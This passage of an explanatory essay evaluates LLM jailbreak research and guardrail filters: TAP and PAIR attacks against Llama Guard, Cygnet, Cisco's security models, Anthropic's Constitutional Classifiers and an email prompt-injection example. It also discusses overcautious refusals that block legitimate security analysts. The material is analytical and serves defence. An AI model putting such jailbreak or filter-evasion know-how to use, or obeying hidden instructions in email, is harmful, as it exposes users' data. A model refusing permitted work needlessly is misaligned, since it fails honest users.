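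Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI Defense, told readers that its test resembled the one in that product, and advised companies to buy third-party guardrails. Its academic partners lend the work credibility, but as co-authors they were not an outside check. The method used for the paper was a better safeguard. Three experts judged the answers without knowing which algorithm had produced them, and they counted an answer as a jailbreak only if all three agreed.

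Cisco's commercial interest is also a poor explanation for its emphasis on DeepSeek. A company that sells protection for every model gains most from showing that nearly all of them are weak, and Cisco's own chart would have supported a headline about Llama and GPT-4o too. Cisco emphasized R1 because it was the model in the news that week. Its commercial interest is more likely to have affected its choice of tests and its recommendations than the accuracy of its jailbreak counts.

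Like Cisco, university and government testers can have an interest in the results. Cisco partly funded Zhou's study, and two of Zhou's collaborators worked at Cisco Research, so the study is not a fully independent check on Cisco's claims. When CAISI published its 2025 results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. No tester in this field is free of interests, so agreement between testers with different interests matters more than how independent any one of them is. The testers agree that R1 was easy to jailbreak but disagree about whether it was easier to jailbreak than other models of its time.

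The most serious objection to outside testing is that it often comes too late. Cisco tested R1 after its release, when people had already downloaded it. Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model already in use, so a published jailbreak may keep working on them indefinitely. DeepSeek didn't even fix the vulnerability in its next model. Testing before release would be more useful, but outsiders can do it only if the developer gives them access, and testers who depend on that access have a reason to soften their criticism.

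Legal requirements could reduce that dependence. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first US state to do so. The EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. However, an auditor can review a company's procedures without attacking its model, so requiring audits does not guarantee a test like Cisco's.

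## Guardrails outside the model and the companies that sell them

A company that builds a chatbot for its customers seldom trains the model itself, so it can do little about weak refusals, but it can put a filter around the model. Kassianik and his co-authors have recommended this since 2023, and their experiments provide evidence on how well it works.

### The case for a separate filter

A filter can cover several developers' models, is quick to update, and can enforce rules that no developer would train into a model. A bank may want its chatbot never to recommend particular shares, and a hospital may want to keep patients' names out of every answer. They can put such rules in the system prompt, but a jailbreak may get the model to ignore them.

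A filter also makes an attacker's search longer. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a filter catches three-quarters of the harmful answers. The chance per attempt falls to 1.25%, and the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts succeeds falls from 79% to 31%. With 120 attempts, it rises back to 78%. In this simplified model, a filter that catches a share c of harmful answers multiplies the attempts needed by about 1/(1 − c). It therefore helps more against people who give up early than against a program that can keep trying for hours.

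### TAP against Llama Guard

Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP again with Meta's filter, Llama Guard, checking every answer. TAP attacked the model and the filter together, so it could adapt to the filter's refusals as well as the model's. They did the same with PAIR, the earlier automated attack they built TAP on. The table gives results for six of the nine models, first without the filter and then with it.

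| Model | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% → 84% | 28.8 → 27.2 | 60% → 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% → 80% | 22.5 → 33.9 | 44% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% → 96% | 16.2 → 50.0 | 78% → 76% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% → 78% | 16.2 → 28.1 | 86% → 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% → 90% | 12.4 → 15.0 | 81% → 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% → 44% | 116.2 → 107.9 | 24% → 48% |

Across all nine models, TAP's average success rate fell only from 78% to 73%. A filter that only removes answers shouldn't make jailbreaks easier to find, so the rises on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 76% to 84% on the latter) probably came from chance differences between runs. Chance could also explain the fall on GPT-4, which was three successes out of 50, compared with a rise of four on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even the fall of eight on Claude 3 Opus could be luck (p ≈ 0.16 by Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs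 as independent). The filter clearly helped only on PaLM-2, where TAP lost ten successes (p ≈ 0.004).

The test was probably a little unfair to Llama Guard. GPT-4, which judged the answers, sometimes counted harmless ones as jailbreaks, but a good filter should let those through. The 150-token limit also meant that Llama Guard could check only the beginning of each answer. It was a small, early filter that Meta had built from Llama-2-7B, so a newer one might do better.

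Llama Guard sometimes made the attack slower. With the filter in place, TAP needed about three times as many queries against GPT-4o, but no more against GPT-4. The simplified model predicts a threefold increase for a filter that catches two-thirds of harmful answers. Robust Intelligence treated the number of queries as a proxy for stealth, because a defender who monitors traffic can spot a burst of requests. A filter may therefore be more useful to a company that watches its logs than one would judge from the success rates alone.

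The filter was more useful against PAIR, the weaker attack, whose success rate halved on GPT-4 Turbo. But on Claude 3 Opus, PAIR's success rate doubled when the researchers added the filter. Chance would not usually produce so large a rise, so something else may have changed between the two runs, which is another reason not to rely on the Claude figures.

### Cygnet's strict filter

Cygnet looks like better evidence for filters. Adversarial Reasoning broke it on only one request in 50, and Sabbaghi and colleagues credited Cygnet's filter with blocking nearly all their attempts.

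However, the researchers did not test Cygnet with the filter off. Cygnet is a variant of a Llama model whose stronger safety training had already halved the attack's success rate. They could read that Llama model's internal probabilities, but had to attack Cygnet with prompts developed on other models. The filter may well account for most of the remaining difference, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the weaker attack.

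It is also easy to make a filter strict by blocking too much. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it did not measure how often Cygnet refuses harmless ones. Because the filter came with the model, its success is no evidence that a third party could do as well.

### What the team advised for its own models

Kassianik's group at Cisco had to make the same decision for the security models it released. The newest of these is Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which works through a problem before answering. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced it, and Kassianik is sixth of the 21 authors. The table combines the report's results with those Weerawardhena and colleagues reported in 2025 for the chat model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. Each percentage is the share of 400 HarmBench requests that the set-up refused or answered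 safely.

| Set-up | Handled safely |
|---|---|
| Chat model | 92% |
| Chat model with Llama Guard | 99% |
| Reasoning model, no system prompt | 54.25% |
| Reasoning model with system prompt | 93.00% |
| Reasoning model with system prompt and Llama Guard | 98.25% |

The new report repeats the earlier advice to add a filter, but the largest improvement came from the system prompt, which counts as part of safety alignment in the sense used here. The prompt prevented 155 of the reasoning model's 183 failures, and Llama Guard, the external filter, then caught 21 of the remaining 28.

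The external filter is still useful because it would stay in place if someone removed the system prompt. Weerawardhena and colleagues point out that users can modify or override the chat model's system prompt, and anyone who deletes the reasoning model's prompt could be left with a model that fails on nearly half of these requests.

Yang and colleagues describe the 98.25% result as "near-complete protection against adversarial prompts". This is misleading because the test again used plain requests, not an automated attack. Weerawardhena and colleagues were more careful, warning that nobody had explicitly trained the chat model to resist jailbreaks. Llama Guard caught at least three-quarters of what the models let through on plain requests, but made little difference against TAP on most targets. The comparison is rough because the models and versions of Llama Guard differ, but it suggests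 that a high score on HarmBench is a poor predictor of how a filter will perform under attack.

The scores are also not precise enough to justify their decimals. Yang and colleagues report 95% for the chat model, three percentage points higher than in the earlier report, and don't explain the difference.

### Refusals that are both too weak and too strict

The same model can be too restrictive for security work, as Weerawardhena and colleagues complain of commercial models, and still have guardrails that are too easy to break, as Kassianik argues.

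A model usually has to guess a user's intentions from the wording of a request. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware spreads may use the same words as a criminal who wants to spread it. If the model refuses both, the criminal can run a program that tries other wordings, while the analyst will probably give up and use another tool. A more cautious model can therefore hinder honest users more than it hinders attackers.

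Some developers respond by removing the refusals. DeepHat, a competing family of security models, is deliberately uncensored. Cisco's team kept only basic refusals in its models.

Filtering also depends on guessing users' intentions, but the company using the filter can choose what to block. A security firm could allow questions about malware and still block hate speech. This is an advantage over refusals that a developer has fixed for everyone. But neither Cisco report measures how many legitimate security questions Llama Guard would block, which is the figure a security team would most need. HarmBench scores don't measure this either, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

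### From AI Firewall to AI Defense

The TAP post of December 2023 is both a research summary and an advertisement. Robust Intelligence placed an invitation to get in touch right after the main findings and another at the end. Cisco's version promotes AI Defense instead of the start-up's AI Firewall and adds an offer of a demo. It also drops the names of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which makes the post less pointed but doesn't change its claims. Cisco's page about the acquisition lists the TAP research alongside a demonstration of AI Defense.

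Neither version of the post reports a test of TAP against the product it promotes. Both list filtering among the protections TAP gets around, then recommend checking inputs and outputs in real time. Cisco's version appeared after the acquisition in October 2024 but does not mention the Llama Guard results from that year's paper. It still lists the finding that more capable models are easier to break, which is no longer in that paper's main text.

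None of this makes TAP's success rates wrong. Commercial bias is a poor explanation for two decisions by Kassianik's team. The team published the Llama Guard results, although a company that sells filters had no commercial reason to do so. It also named Meta's filter, not Cisco's product, when it advised users of its own security models.

The commercial interest is a better reason to question whether the problem justifies the remedy. Weak refusals justify buying a filter only if the filter stops attacks that the model fails to refuse. The best evidence on this in Kassianik's papers is the disappointing result for Llama Guard. In 2023, Robust Intelligence's own researchers overcame guardrails used by the chipmaker Nvidia and got a model to release personal information, according to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*. A customer would be wise to ask for a similar test of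 AI Defense before buying it. Yaron Singer, the start-up's co-founder, told the magazine that AI's vulnerabilities can never be fully resolved.

### Filters that developers build themselves

Developers can also build their own filters, with some advantages over outside suppliers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to recognise requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. When the company offered rewards for breaking that version, one person or team found a universal jailbreak.

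Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had got past the earlier one by making a request and its answer look harmless when the filters read them separately, so the researchers built a classifier that reads the whole exchange. They paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

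The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system (about one per 53,000) and two in 226,000 queries to the new one (about one per 113,000). The apparent improvement is encouraging, but with so few discoveries, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Both rates are far lower than TAP's results against Llama Guard might suggest. The comparison is loose, though, because TAP only had to find a separate prompt for each request, while Anthropic's testers were looking for something harder.

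Disguising a prompt to get it past a filter can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two disguises that attackers had used and applied them to graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attack success rate that counts only whether the model complied would not reflect this benefit of filtering.

The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions. It needs little computing power, partly because its first stage reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. An outside supplier can't read these in a closed model, so a filter built to work with any model can't use this information, though the model's developer can.

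These results are strong evidence that a good filter can make jailbreaking much harder, but only for a narrow set of topics. They are of little use to a bank worried about bad financial advice. Anthropic also tested its own product, so it has the same kind of interest in the outcome as Cisco. Its researchers do disclose that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

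### Whether companies should buy filters at all

Sander Schulhoff, who runs the red-teaming competition HackAPrompt, thinks guardrail products are mostly a waste of money. The summary of his December 2025 interview in Lenny's Newsletter, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, says the guardrails companies buy "don't actually work". He explains why in an essay, *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*.

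Schulhoff describes a typical sale, in an account he calls somewhat speculative. The seller runs an automated attack on a customer's model, presents the alarming results and offers a guardrail as the solution. The TAP post follows much the same pattern. Schulhoff argues that automated attacks work on every model, so the results are no reason to buy anything. He also objects that sellers usually test guardrails with fixed prompts written to fool other models. Kassianik's team avoided that mistake when it ran TAP against Llama Guard, and the results support Schulhoff.

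His claim that guardrails don't work at all is too strong. He argues that there are so many possible prompts that a filter that stops 99% of attacks still lets through more than anyone could test. That would be true of any defence. Defences should be judged by how long attackers take to find a prompt that works. Schulhoff replies that guardrails slowed people down in his competitions but didn't put them off. But people who enter a competition to break guardrails are likely to be unusually persistent. Anthropic's testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each attack that got its older system to answer all eight questions, and many would-be criminals would presumably give up sooner.

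Schulhoff's better argument is that only a model's developer can do much to prevent serious harm. If a shop's chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the user can ask the underlying model directly. This weakens the TAP post's case for selling filters to ordinary businesses, since bomb-making is its main example. Schulhoff does see some use for narrow guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. The case for a third-party filter is also strongest when the filter enforces a company's own rules. Schulhoff sells courses and red-teaming, so he too has a commercial interest in the advice companies follow.

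Schulhoff is more worried about AI systems that can act. An email assistant might read a message containing hidden instructions and forward private mail to an attacker. He recommends ordinary security measures, such as restricting which data a system can reach and running its code in isolation. When TAP came out in December 2023, the computer security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt similarly argued in WIRED that companies should limit what a jailbroken model can reach.

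If a user wants only a summary of recent emails, for instance, the assistant doesn't need permission to send any. Instructions hidden in an email may still fool the model, but it can't forward the mail. Limits like this don't prevent offensive or dangerous text, and they help less when a task requires the assistant to both read and send. But they work even when nobody has noticed the attack, so a company whose AI can act on its behalf should probably set them before it pays for a filter.
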